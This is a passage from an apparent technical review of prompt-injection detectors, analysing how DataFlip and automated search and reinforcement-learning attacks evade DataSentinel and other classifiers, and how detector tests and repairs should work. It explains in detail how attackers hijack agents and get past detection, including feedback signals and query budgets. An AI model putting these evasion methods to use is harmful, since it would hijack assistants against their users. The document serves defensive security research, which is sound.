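There is only one column of detection rates because the detector's output does not depend on the backend LLM. On the six tasks other than summarisation, the detector missed 93.4% of the inputs on average, close to the 94.8% from the key recovery test. The same model had caught every instance of Combined Attack in the same set-up. It almost never followed the defender's instruction to repeat the key when the data contained an ordinary injection, so its misses on DataFlip must come almost entirely from following the attacker's text, as the theory predicts.

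(The paper's printed formula for the detection rate counts the inputs for which the key is present, which is the share that pass. This must be a slip. A detector that caught 98.67% of the hate detection inputs would have brought the attack success value close to zero, and for GPT-4.1 it only fell from 46% to 45%.)

The detection rates are less precise than would be expected from 600 inputs. DataFlip replaces all of the target data, so nothing from the target task should reach the detection LLM. If the same 100 injected examples were used for all six target tasks, and the model always gave the same output for the same prompt, every detection rate would be a whole percentage. Six of the seven rates aren't, so something varied, and the paper doesn't explain what. If many of the 600 inputs were near copies of each other, a difference as small as that between 11.83% and 12.67% isn't meaningful.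 The gap between summarisation and the other tasks is far too large to be explained by near copies.

### How the detector and the backend LLM combine

The attack success value of 88.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet on sentiment analysis is the highest in the table. Without a detector, the attack scored 93.8%, and the detector caught 6.33% of the inputs. If it caught good and bad attacks equally often, the result should have been

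$$0.938 \times (1 - 0.0633) = 0.879,$$

or 87.9%, slightly below the reported value.

If each answer is either right or wrong, the percentages can be converted to counts. Without a detector, 563 of the 600 inputs would have got the attacker's answer from Claude. With it, 533 did. The detector flagged 38 inputs, of which 30 (79%) would have worked, compared with 533 of the 562 that passed (95%). The detector therefore caught slightly more failing attacks than it would have by flagging inputs at random, and the attacker lost a little less than the product implies.

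The same calculation for GPT-4.1 on sentiment analysis gives the opposite result. About 70% of the inputs that the detector caught would have succeeded, against 64% of all inputs. The differences go both ways across the table, and the simple product is usually a good approximation. The few DataFlip inputs that DataSentinel caught were generally no more likely to succeed than the ones it missed, although its detection LLM is supposed to catch the attacks most likely to succeed.

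The detector reduced the attack success value from about 61% to about 56%, averaged over the four backend LLMs and the six tasks other than summarisation. The backend LLMs' own behaviour had a larger effect. GPT-4.1 was right 98% of the time when Choudhary and colleagues asked it directly to detect spam. It scored 62.5% when the same task arrived inside DataFlip with no detector present, presumably because it often did something other than the attacker's task. Adding the detector lowered the score to 59.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 99% when asked directly and 89% when the request came from the attacker, so an application built on it had much less protection to begin with.

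The paper gives only averages over the six target tasks. A score of 62.5% could mean that the attack works at about that rate whatever the user asked for, or that it nearly always works against some requests and seldom against others. The difference would matter to an attacker who can guess the user's request.

### What the attack success value leaves out

The 28 attack success values average about 50%, well below the 88% maximum given in the paper's abstract. But the average understates how often the attack took control, because the score also depends on how well the backend LLM does the injected task. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 14.3% on grammar correction under attack, but it scored 1.1% when asked directly, so its low score under attack is little evidence that it resisted the attack.

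Oddly, the attack can score higher than a direct request for the same task. Choudhary and colleagues also saw this with Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout on grammar correction, and suggest that the attack's wording makes models follow instructions better. A more mundane explanation is that chat models tend to add comments to a corrected sentence, which lowers their score on an automatic measure, and the attack happened to produce answers with fewer comments. In either case, the score for a direct request isn't a strict maximum, and Choudhary and colleagues call it a loose upper bound.

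The test scores summaries by how many words and phrases they share with a reference summary, so even a good summary may score low. The four backend LLMs scored between 36% and 43% when asked directly to summarise. An attack success value of 11.5% is therefore a larger share of the possible score for summarisation than for spam detection.

None of the seven injected tasks is harmful, so the experiments don't show whether a backend LLM that labels a film review for an attacker would also write a phishing email. All four backend LLMs date from 2025, and models released since then may be better at ignoring instructions in outside data or better at following DataFlip. Newer releases don't affect the detection rates, because the detection LLM is the same public model now as it was then.

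### Why summarisation was different

DataSentinel caught 53.5% of the inputs when the injected task was summarisation. The most likely explanation for the difference is that its developers had trained it on summarisation, though Choudhary and colleagues only note the overlap and don't test whether it was the cause. If training had made the model especially likely to follow a request for a summary, it might have started summarising without following the rest of the attacker's text, leaving the key out of its output.

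Alternatively, the model may be easier to distract with tasks that call for a written answer than with tasks that call for a label. But grammar correction also calls for a written answer, and the detector caught only 2.5% of those inputs. Having a longer text to work on might also have contributed. Retraining DataSentinel on a different task, such as spam detection, would settle the question. If training is the cause, spam detection should become the task it catches best.

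DataSentinel flagged only one clean text in 700, so Choudhary and colleagues are wrong, or at least misleading, to dismiss the 53.5% as "hardly better than random chance". A coin toss would catch half of the contaminated inputs, but it would also flag half of the clean ones. An operator who knew that attackers would only inject summarisation tasks would have good reason to keep DataSentinel, because it cut the average attack success value for that task from about 26% to 11%.

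Attackers choose the task, though, and few want a summary. The summarisation result shows that the detection rate depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. The stranger in the email example wants a reply with a malicious link, which isn't much like any of the seven tasks, so the detection rate for that email could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 54%. Even at 54%, nearly half of the stranger's emails would get through.

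### The headline figures and their versions

All these results come from the second version of the paper, dated July 2025. Its abstract gives detection rates "as low as 1.5%" and success rates of up to 88%, the latter for Claude 4 Sonnet on sentiment analysis. The 1.5% refers to hate detection, for which the results table gives 1.33%. With 600 inputs, the two figures differ by one detection (nine versus eight).

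Choudhary and colleagues published the paper at AISec 2025, an ACM workshop on AI and security. The abstract for that publication, as posted on a co-author's website, gives the same two figures. The abstract of the third version instead gives a detection rate of 0% and a success rate of 91%.

The newer pair of figures could reflect only a small change in the results. Both are extremes, the lowest detection rate for any task and the highest success rate for any combination of task and backend LLM. If the experiment stayed the same size, eight fewer detections on one task and about two more percentage points on one combination would be enough to produce them. A detection rate of 0% on one task also doesn't mean that DataSentinel misses every DataFlip attack. Even on that task, zero detections in 600 independent inputs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. For a buyer who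 wants one number for DataFlip, the average detection rate over all seven tasks is more useful. It was 13% in the second version.

### Did fine-tuning make the detector worse?

Choudhary and colleagues also ran DataFlip against untuned Mistral-7B. The fine-tuned model missed between 46.5% and 98.7% of the attacks, depending on the injected task, while the untuned model missed 4.5% to 11.7%. The gap was 93 percentage points on grammar correction. They conclude that DataSentinel's fine-tuning doesn't improve robustness and makes the detector much worse against DataFlip.

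But their untuned model flagged 79% to 100% of the clean texts. The averages over the seven tasks show how this affects the comparison.

| Share flagged | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 88% | 0.1% |
| Combined Attack | 98% | 100% |
| DataFlip | 92% | 13% |

The untuned model caught 92% of the DataFlip inputs, but it also flagged 88% of clean inputs, so it beat random alarms at the same rate by only about four percentage points. The fine-tuned model caught 13% of the DataFlip inputs and flagged almost nothing else, so by this measure it distinguished DataFlip from clean data better than the untuned model did. Neither would be much use against the attack, but an operator who looked only at the false negative rates and went back to the untuned model would block nearly all of their users' mail.

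The untuned detector in *DataSentinel* flagged only 1% to 10% of the clean texts. The likely cause of the difference is still the base version of Mistral-7B, which Choudhary and colleagues link to. A base model has only learned to continue text, so when it gets a request to repeat a key, followed by an email, it may well continue the email. Its output wouldn't contain the key, so the detector would flag the email whether it was clean or not.

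This is a conjecture, since *DataSentinel*'s untuned detector may have used the same base model with a different prompt format. If it is right, it changes what the comparison measures. Fine-tuning would have taught the base model both to repeat the key on clean data and to follow injected instructions on contaminated data. DataFlip works only if the detection LLM can follow instructions. A model that can't follow them is safe from DataFlip but also useless as a detector, so almost any training that made it useful would also have made it vulnerable.

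An untuned model that reliably repeats the key on clean data, like the one in *DataSentinel*'s own tests, would probably also miss most DataFlip attacks. If it missed about as many as the fine-tuned model, the weakness would be in known-answer detection as a whole, and DataSentinel's training would have made little difference. If it missed far fewer, Choudhary and colleagues would be right that the training did harm. Their key recovery test could also have helped distinguish these cases, but they report it only for the fine-tuned model.

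Their case against DataSentinel doesn't depend on this comparison, because missing a known attack 87% of the time is a failure regardless of how the untuned version would have performed.

### Why DataSentinel's developers caught a similar attack

*DataSentinel* reports a false negative rate of 0.00 on two hand-written adaptive attacks, both with sentiment analysis as the injected task. Choudhary and colleagues write that DataFlip is similar in structure to those attacks, yet with the same injected task, DataFlip evaded the released model 93.7% of the time. They don't explain why the results differ so much.

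Some possible reasons can be ruled out. Both groups used the same detection instruction and secret key. The copy of the model that Choudhary and colleagues downloaded seems to have worked properly, because it raised almost no false alarms and caught every Combined Attack. The backend LLMs differed (*DataSentinel* used Llama-3-8B-Instruct by default), but the backend LLM does not affect whether data passes the detector.

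The most obvious remaining difference is that DataSentinel's developers added their attack to a benign text, whereas DataFlip replaces that text, so the detection LLM receives only the detection instruction and the attack. The benign text could matter in two ways, though both are conjecture. It separates the attack from the detection instruction, which may make it harder for the model to connect the two. It also makes the input look more like an ordinary injection, which is harmless text with a command in it. If the contaminated examples in DataSentinel's training mostly looked like that, the model would have had plenty of practice at not repeating the key for such inputs, and much less practice with data containing only an attack.

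The wording also differs, and two texts that follow the same plan can get very different results from an LLM, particularly a small one like Mistral-7B. The developers' versions may have been less clear to the model. A false negative rate of 0.00 on both means that the detection LLM essentially never output the key, so it must have done something else with the attacker's text, such as labelling the review straight away.

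The two groups also had different incentives to keep trying. Developers who test their own defence with a hand-written attack can publish the result if the attack fails, while someone trying to break the defence will rewrite the attack and try again. Even when everyone acts in good faith, a failed hand-written attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence, especially if the defence's own developers wrote the attack.

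Running DataFlip and the two earlier attacks against the released model, each with and without benign text, could separate the effect of that text from the effect of the wording. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, since the model and Choudhary and colleagues' evaluation code are both public. If DataFlip fails when the benign text is included, the text is what matters, but if the earlier attacks still fail without it, the wording is what matters.

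Whether benign text helps the detector would matter to anyone who runs DataSentinel on an inbox. If it does, an assistant that joined fifty emails and checked them as one string would be harder to fool than one that checked each email separately. A separate check gives the attacker the same conditions as in the DataFlip tests, with nothing between the detection instruction and the attack. The joint check has a serious drawback, because one alarm blocks all fifty emails. It also might not help for long, because an attacker who knew that the application joined its emails could adapt the attack.

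## Automated attacks that learn from a detector's answers

DataFlip's text stays the same however the detector responds. An attacker who can keep sending queries can instead use a program that sends a text, scores the response and uses the score to choose the next text. This method requires only enough feedback to tell a better attempt from a worse one, whereas Choudhary and colleagues had to understand known-answer detection well enough to see its flaw.

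### Turning responses into scores

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop that proposes some texts, scores them, and uses the best to propose more. A search keeps a pool of candidate texts, often has an LLM rewrite the promising ones, and starts again for each new target. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts an attacking LLM's weights so that it produces more texts like those that scored well. The training takes many queries, but the trained LLM can then write attacks on inputs it wasn't trained on.

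Both methods need scores that differ. If the first thousand attempts fail, and the attacker learns only that they failed, every text scores zero and the program has no basis for choosing among them. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that randomly sampled attack text almost never makes an agent take the specific action the attacker wants, so standard methods get no signal to improve on. This seems to favour known-answer detection, which returns only pass or block.

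Richer feedback, such as the probability of the key, avoids the problem. Feedback can also come from text, as in the search attacks by Nasr and colleagues, where a second LLM read what the target did after each attempt and graded the attempt from one to ten. Knowing why an attempt failed also helps. The adaptive attack that Geng and colleagues built for PIArena checks whether the defence caught the text or the backend LLM ignored it, because the text must be stealthier if it was caught and more forceful if it was ignored.

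### Four detectors under search

Nasr and colleagues ran their search against four detectors. ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small fine-tuned classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The researchers paired each detector with an AI agent on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. After each attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, along with the agent's output. An attack counted only if it evaded the detector and the agent carried out the injected task.

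The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the backend LLM. The median query count includes only scenarios in which the search succeeded. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Standard attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
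| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the standard attack every time, but the search bypassed it in 71% of scenarios. When the search succeeded, the detectors had typically added 8 to 33 queries to the attack. ProtectAI and PIGuard also reduced the number of user tasks completed by almost half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the little robustness they saw would remain if an operator tuned the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate. PromptGuard had little effect on either the user's tasks or the attacks.

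The choice of backend LLM mattered about as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but their searches mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the extra budget would probably have to go into new searches rather than longer ones.

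Human attackers did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, participants in the researchers' competition collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to 500 people succeeded, and the search ran only once. But the best single participant to attempt all 29 broke 75%.

### The learned attack on DataSentinel

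In a separate attack on DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning and kept its developers' rule that an attack succeeds only if it both evades detection and hijacks the application. The application asked for either sentiment analysis or spam detection, and the attacker added a prefix to the data to try to make the model do the other task.

In each session, the attacking LLM made five attempts on one sample and saw the system's output and a score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample, or 160 attempts, and used the scores to update the attacking LLM. The score was based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text. It was the perplexity of the attacker's desired answer plus 1.5 times the detection LLM's perplexity on the secret key, and lower scores were better for the attacker.

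This goal is nearly the same as that of the inner step in DataSentinel's training. The developers had therefore trained the detector against the right kind of attack, but their method didn't find the strongest examples.

The attack made the backend LLM do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about the same as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues say it bypassed the detector in every case. Early in training, the system immediately refused the attacker's simple prompts. Midway, the attacking LLM found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Its scores rose more gradually against other defences.

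The attacker in this test had more than query-only access to text, because computing the key's perplexity requires the detection LLM's token probabilities, which anyone can get by downloading DataSentinel's public model. The attacker still had less access than the one DataSentinel's developers tested, which used gradients and failed on six of the seven target tasks. For this detector, at least, the method of attack mattered more than the level of access.

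### What the learned attack shares with DataFlip

Different research groups developed DataFlip and the learned attack using different methods, and both attacks passed DataSentinel while completing the attacker's task. DataSentinel's weakness is therefore not limited to one hand-written template. The learned attack kept the target data after its injected text, whereas DataFlip replaced all of it, so benign text after an attack evidently doesn't ensure detection. Benign text might still help if it came before the attack, as it did in the hand-written attacks that DataSentinel's developers caught.

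It's less clear that the two attacks exploit the same flaw. DataFlip causes Type II failures, in which the detection LLM outputs the key by following the attacker's text. The successful learned text that Nasr and colleagues publish as an example instead redefines the task so that a review's sentiment becomes a clue to whether the review is spam. It never refers to a key or asks the model to repeat anything. If the detection LLM output the key with that text in its prompt, it was probably following the defender's request, which would be a Type I failure. The training score couldn't distinguish the two types of failure, because it rewarded a likely key regardless of the cause.

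One example isn't enough to settle this, and Nasr and colleagues say that the attacker converged on a string that exploits specific details of the mechanism. The detection LLM's full outputs would help show which instruction it was following. The answer matters for repairing the detector, because a change that prevents the attacker's text from calling for the key would block DataFlip but might not block the learned attack.

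Their attack on MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice, more clearly shares DataFlip's broad idea. Given full details of MELON, the search quickly found a conditional attack, which behaves one way in the real run and another in the check. A program found this attack using a description of the defence and some feedback.

The success rates of the two attacks on DataSentinel aren't comparable. Random guessing on a task with two possible labels would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 80% on such a task is less impressive than it would be on a harder one. DataFlip's scores cover seven injected tasks, some of them much harder.

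### Judges that reveal their confidence

*Auditing the Gatekeepers*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, also relied on probabilities. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested LLM judges, which are models that decide whether a text breaks a policy or rate the quality of an answer. Its tool, AdvJudge-Zero, searches for short, ordinary-looking strings that change a judge's decision from block to allow. Unit 42 reports a 99% success rate across several widely used types of model.

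*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the paper behind the tool, reports that the attack flipped over 90% of decisions on 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, in tests on six judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The paper mainly studies judges whose grades are used to train other models, so the rates may differ for judges that look for injections. Palo Alto Networks sells products against this kind of attack, which is a reason to prefer the paper's numbers to the headline.

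Unit 42's tool tracks the gap between the judge's scores for "allow" and "block", which an ordinary user of a deployed judge wouldn't see, although Unit 42 says the tool treats the judge as an opaque box. Nasr and colleagues got the same kind of signal from the probability of the key when they attacked DataSentinel. An operator can withhold these numbers, so it matters whether an attacker could succeed without them.

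### Learning from success and failure alone

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking LLM using only black-box reward signals from the target LLMs. The paper reports that RL-Hammer can evade multiple prompt injection detectors. Successes are rare early in training, so RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model and the defended one at the same time, which means the attacker needs a second, easier target. *Learning to Inject* claims competitive results with much less access to the target environment and a smaller query budget.

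*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can query the whole defended application and see its output. The reward is one if the output carries out the injected task and zero if it doesn't. The attacker therefore gets no probabilities, and the reward doesn't reveal whether the detector or the backend LLM caused a failure. But PISmith also gives the attacking LLM the user's request and the surrounding text, neither of which the stranger in the email example knows.

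To learn from rare successes, PISmith keeps its attacks varied while almost all of them fail, and gives extra weight to the few that work. Against Meta-SecAlign, an LLM fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, standard reinforcement learning succeeded 5% of the time with a single attempt, and PISmith succeeded 87% of the time.

Yin and colleagues also tested PISmith against three detectors, including DataSentinel. The backend LLM was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and the data came from 13 benchmarks of question answering, retrieval and long documents. Some injected tasks require a phishing link in the response, which is much closer to the stranger's email than a sentiment label is. The table shows averages over all 13 benchmarks.

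| Detector | Score on ordinary tasks | Combined Attack succeeds | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

DataSentinel looks like the best of the three at stopping attacks and the worst for ordinary users. The averages hide a split, though. If every attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

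$$1 - (1 - 0.52)^{10} \approx 0.999.$$

The measured figure was only 63%, so DataSentinel must have blocked some kinds of input nearly always and others hardly ever.

DataSentinel mostly withstood PISmith on benchmarks where it was also blocking legitimate work. On the four question-answering benchmarks, the application scored at least 98% on ordinary tasks with DataSentinel running, and PISmith succeeded on 84% of single attempts. On the six long-document benchmarks, PISmith's average success rate fell to 18%, but DataSentinel also lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 48% to 13%. On one of these benchmarks, which asks the model to find a passage, the ordinary-task score fell from 100% to 8%. If blocked inputs score zero, DataSentinel flagged roughly nine in ten clean documents in that benchmark. Perhaps a small model often fails to repeat the key when a long document follows the request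 to do so.

A much simpler attack, which just adds the injected task to the data, also did surprisingly well. On the question-answering benchmarks, it succeeded 51% of the time with DataSentinel running, compared with 16% for the more forceful Combined Attack. A plain request is easier for the detection LLM to overlook, so that LLM may well have repeated the key. Without a detector, Qwen3-4B followed 88% of the same requests. This is what one would expect if the backend LLM is easier to hijack than the detection LLM, which DataSentinel's training was meant to prevent.

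The paper shares an author with *DataSentinel*, so this isn't simply a rival's test. The test is also better evidence about a query-only attacker than the one by Nasr and colleagues, because the only feedback was success or failure. Withholding the detector's probabilities evidently isn't enough to protect it.

### Rate limits, logs and practice at home

PISmith used 15,000 queries to train its attack on Meta-SecAlign, and RL-Hammer used about 30,000. If a mail provider let each sender deliver ten messages a day to an inbox, 15,000 attempts from one address would take about four years. The 46 queries the search typically needed against PIGuard would take five days. Such a limit would therefore stop reinforcement learning on a live inbox but not a short search, though an attacker with several addresses could send queries faster.

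Logs should help operators detect the short search, since dozens of blocked variants of one request give plenty of warning if somebody reviews the blocked messages and they aren't lost among false alarms. An outside attacker also gets much less feedback from someone else's inbox than the search got in these experiments.

None of this matters if the attacker trains against a local copy of DataSentinel, where 15,000 queries at 1.6 seconds each would take less than seven hours. The attacker would also need the backend LLM or something similar, and a provider might notice thousands of odd queries from one account. But the training data may not have to resemble the victim's data very closely. Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, and it then worked on benchmarks it hadn't seen. An attacker who had trained PISmith in advance could succeed with the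 first email.

Operators can at least hide rejection messages from attackers, since PIArena's adaptive attack uses them. An email assistant can warn its user about a blocked message without telling the sender. This is harder for a public chatbot, because the person who receives the warning may be the attacker.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how much hiding a target model's reasoning from the attacker protects it. Their attacker is a group of LLM agents that share notes while searching for an injection. They mostly switched off defences outside the model, so their results are about the backend LLM. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, hiding the reasoning raised the share of scenarios in which the target withstood 150 attempts from 61% to 73%. When they replaced the attacker with the more capable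 Gemini 4 Argon and kept the reasoning hidden, the share fell to 34%.

### What a detector test should report

A test should score evasion and hijacking jointly, as Choudhary and colleagues did, and its attacker should pursue both at once. *BASIS* (2026) proposes a detector based on an LLM's internal attention patterns and tests it with adaptive attacks that optimise a combined score for hijacking the model and evading the detector, although one of these attacks needs white-box access.

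*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports detection separately for attacks that hijacked the target and attacks that didn't. Of its 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 worked on Qwen and 569 on Gemma, even after the researchers had replaced some failures with stronger versions. Most of a detector's score on the whole set would therefore come from catching attacks that failed anyway.

The result also depends on how many queries the attacker is allowed. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round attacks on applications that were supposed to keep a secret. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would have passed a 200-round test.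 A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries, and a curve of success against queries is better. Test reports should also name the attacking model, since a result from last year's attacker may be a poor guide to this year's.

"Black-box" is too vague a description of the attacker's feedback, because people have used it both for tools that read a judge's token scores and for tools that learn only whether the attack worked. *PIDS-Bench* clearly states that its attacker gets no feedback, so its results don't measure how well detectors withstand an attacker who adapts.

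Evaluations need to measure false positives on the same kind of data as the attacks, or a detector that blocks nearly every long document will look robust. The false positive rate can also depend on how refusals are counted. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web pages, found that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages. It reports results with refusals counted as alarms and with those pages excluded. The first set of results fits an operator who blocks every page the detector refuses to judge. The benchmark also includes an adaptive test, in which a program revises each failed injection after reading the agent's response.

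A detector needs to be tested against several kinds of attack. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few patterns that work, so a developer who blocked those patterns could report a large improvement without making other attacks any harder. The RL-Hammer paper found that rewarding an attacker for variety led it to game the measure of variety. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for others to try, both of which DataSentinel's developers did.

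## Repairs to known-answer detection and defences that replace it

An operator whose detector misses DataFlip can repair it or replace it. Choudhary and colleagues consider three repairs: training the detection LLM on adaptive attacks, hiding the detection instruction, and checking slices of the data separately. They reject all three by argument, without testing them, though other researchers' experiments bear on some of their objections.

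### Training the detection LLM on adaptive attacks

DataFlip passes the check because the detection LLM outputs the key when the attacker's text tells it to. A developer could collect such texts and train the model to withhold the key when its input contains one. If the training worked, the attacker could no longer rely on the model to follow that instruction, and each check would take no longer than before.

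Choudhary and colleagues object that the number of texts with the same effect is practically unbounded, so the training would cover only a few of them. That alone doesn't show the training would fail, because models can generalise from examples, though sometimes they do it badly. Ordinary injections can also be worded in endless ways, yet DataSentinel caught nearly all of those in its original tests after training on 500 examples.

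Their better argument is that preventing Type II failure would require the developer to teach the model to follow every injected instruction except those that lead to the key. That exception is hard to learn, and an attacker who knows about it can look for borderline wordings.

A fair test would involve training the model on some wordings of DataFlip, having other people write new attacks against the trained model, and measuring its false alarms. We would learn very little from testing on the original template. DataSentinel's developers are best placed to run this experiment because their training code isn't public.

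### Hiding or varying the detection instruction

DataFlip also uses the known template of the detection instruction. An operator could keep the wording private or randomise it for each check, so that the attacker no longer knows what the request for the key looks like. This has almost no downside with an untuned model. With DataSentinel it might raise the false positive rate, because the developers fine-tuned and tested the model with one template.

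Choudhary and colleagues reply that the attacker doesn't need the exact wording, only text that makes a model behave one way when the prompt asks for a key and another way when it asks for the user's task. They didn't test DataFlip against a reworded instruction, although that would be one of the easier experiments in this field.

They are probably right about an attacker who can send queries and see which texts pass. Nasr and colleagues' search usually beat MELON even without explicit knowledge of the defence. An attacker who sends one email and never hears back is in a worse position, because a text that works with one template may fail with another. Varying the wording therefore seems worth doing where it adds no overhead, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

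### Checking slices of the data

An email that evades the detector may still contain a plain command. If the detector checks pieces of the email separately, one piece may contain that command without the wording that protects it, and the detection LLM may then follow the command and omit the key. The attacker would no longer control what surrounds the command during the check.

Choudhary and colleagues object that there are too many slices to check. A text of $n$ units has $n(n+1)/2$ contiguous slices, so an email of 200 words has 20,100, and checking them at 1.6 seconds each takes almost nine hours. Slicing by sentence is much faster. An email of ten sentences has 55 slices, which take about a minute and a half to check. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If DataSentinel had an independent 0.14% chance of wrongly flagging each clean slice, it would flag about 7% of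 clean ten-sentence emails.

Short slices also seem to be harder to classify. *PromptLocate* split contaminated texts into small segments, and DataSentinel missed 81% of the contaminated ones, although it rarely misclassified the same texts whole. A version retrained on segments still missed 63%. Some of the missed segments held only the attacker's data and no instruction, so a known-answer detector could hardly have caught them. In another test, the researchers spread one injection over three product reviews and mixed them with seven genuine ones. DataSentinel checked each review separately, missing 69% of the contaminated ones and flagging 60% of the genuine ones.

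*PromptLocate* does much better by checking growing groups of segments. It finds the earliest segment that, together with everything before it, triggers the detector, then removes that segment and repeats the search until the remaining text passes. On the product reviews, this cut misses to 2% and false alarms to 1%. The method takes about 11 seconds per text on a modest GPU.

The search starts only after the detector has flagged the whole text, so DataFlip would usually escape it. *PromptLocate* acknowledges that an attack which evades the detector also evades localisation, and its eight adaptive attacks all assume that detection has already happened. The method is more useful after an alarm, when the application could remove the located text and continue with the remaining data instead of discarding everything. Removing the located text cut the attacks' success rate from 65% to zero on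 AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 92% to 5% on its Slack tasks.

*WebSentinel* (2026) uses less computation on web pages by first picking out segments that look as if they might contain an injection, then checking only those. It flags the page if any segment fails. An attacker can therefore also evade detection by writing a segment that the first step doesn't pick out.

Choudhary and colleagues also object to slicing because an attacker can adapt the injected instruction so that no single slice looks like a plain command. This seems likely but has not been demonstrated. The known weakness of slicing is its low accuracy on short slices.

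### Classifiers that never follow the data

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector must stop relying on a model that follows the attacker's instructions, which reduces the detection LLM to a classifier that reads the email and outputs a label. Type II failure can't occur because there is no key for the attacker's text to tell the model to output. The attacker can still search for wording that gets the label "clean", and Nasr and colleagues' search usually found it.

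*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compares classifiers with several other kinds of defence against five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, with Qwen3-4B as the backend LLM. The table gives averages over the five attacks, except for the last column, which covers 97 tasks with no attack.

| Defence | Kind | Attack succeeds | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
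| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer detector | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | System design | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Trained backend LLM | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIGuard stopped most of these attacks. PromptGuard stopped every instance of two older attacks, but it only reduced the success rate of an attack that imitates tool schemas from 42% with no defence to 31%.

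DataSentinel performed poorly even against attacks that were not adapted to it. It also slowed the agent from 3.5 to 7.7 seconds per run with no defence to between 15.5 and 43.8 seconds, depending on the type of task.

All three detectors discard the whole tool output when they raise an alarm, including the data the agent needs for the user's task, so an attacker can disrupt the agent's work just by triggering an alarm. The worst case was PromptGuard under an attack that imitates a chat's formatting. Only one of 420 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished just 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% for an agent with no defence.

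### Detectors that read the model's internal signals

Choudhary and colleagues recommend detectors that examine how a model arrives at its output, for example by measuring which parts of the prompt it attends to. One such detector, Attention Tracker, relies on the observation that an injection draws the model's attention away from the user's task and towards the injected text, as *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. The detector measures this shift in a single pass. It has no key to protect, and a query-only attacker can't see the measurements. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

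Other detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Probes often score very well, but for reasons that may have little to do with injections. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) mentions a web agent for which metadata alone perfectly separated attacks from harmless inputs. A probe could therefore score perfectly on that data without having learned anything about injected text. The paper also warns that an attacker who knows about a probe can optimise text to make the activations look harmless, but it didn't test this.

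*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe that reads one layer of Qwen3-4B. The probe caught every plain injection at a false positive rate of 5%. The researchers then used gradients to find a suffix that lowered the probe's score while the model still obeyed the injection, and the detection rate fell to 47.5%. This attack needs white-box access, so a query-only attacker would probably do worse unless they could practise on a copy of the same model, which is possible here because Qwen3-4B is public. The paper recommends the probe as an additional signal that takes little compute, rather than as a standalone defence. That seems right, especially as a 5% false positive rate would mean about 500 false alarms in 10,000 harmless emails.

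*BASIS* also tests its probe with a genetic search, which evolves ordinary-looking text and needs the probe's score but no gradients. This is closer to what an outsider could do if the operator exposed scores. However, the injections in *BASIS* are designed to make the model print one of 98 fixed strings, such as an announcement that it has been hacked. An injection that requests a plausible business email could produce quite different internal states in the model.

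### Training the backend LLM to resist

Models trained with StruQ or SecAlign to ignore injected instructions were useless as detection LLMs, but a backend LLM should ignore those instructions. If the training works, an assistant can receive a stranger's email containing an injection and summarise it like any other email. This defence requires whoever builds the application to train the model or buy one that has already been trained this way.

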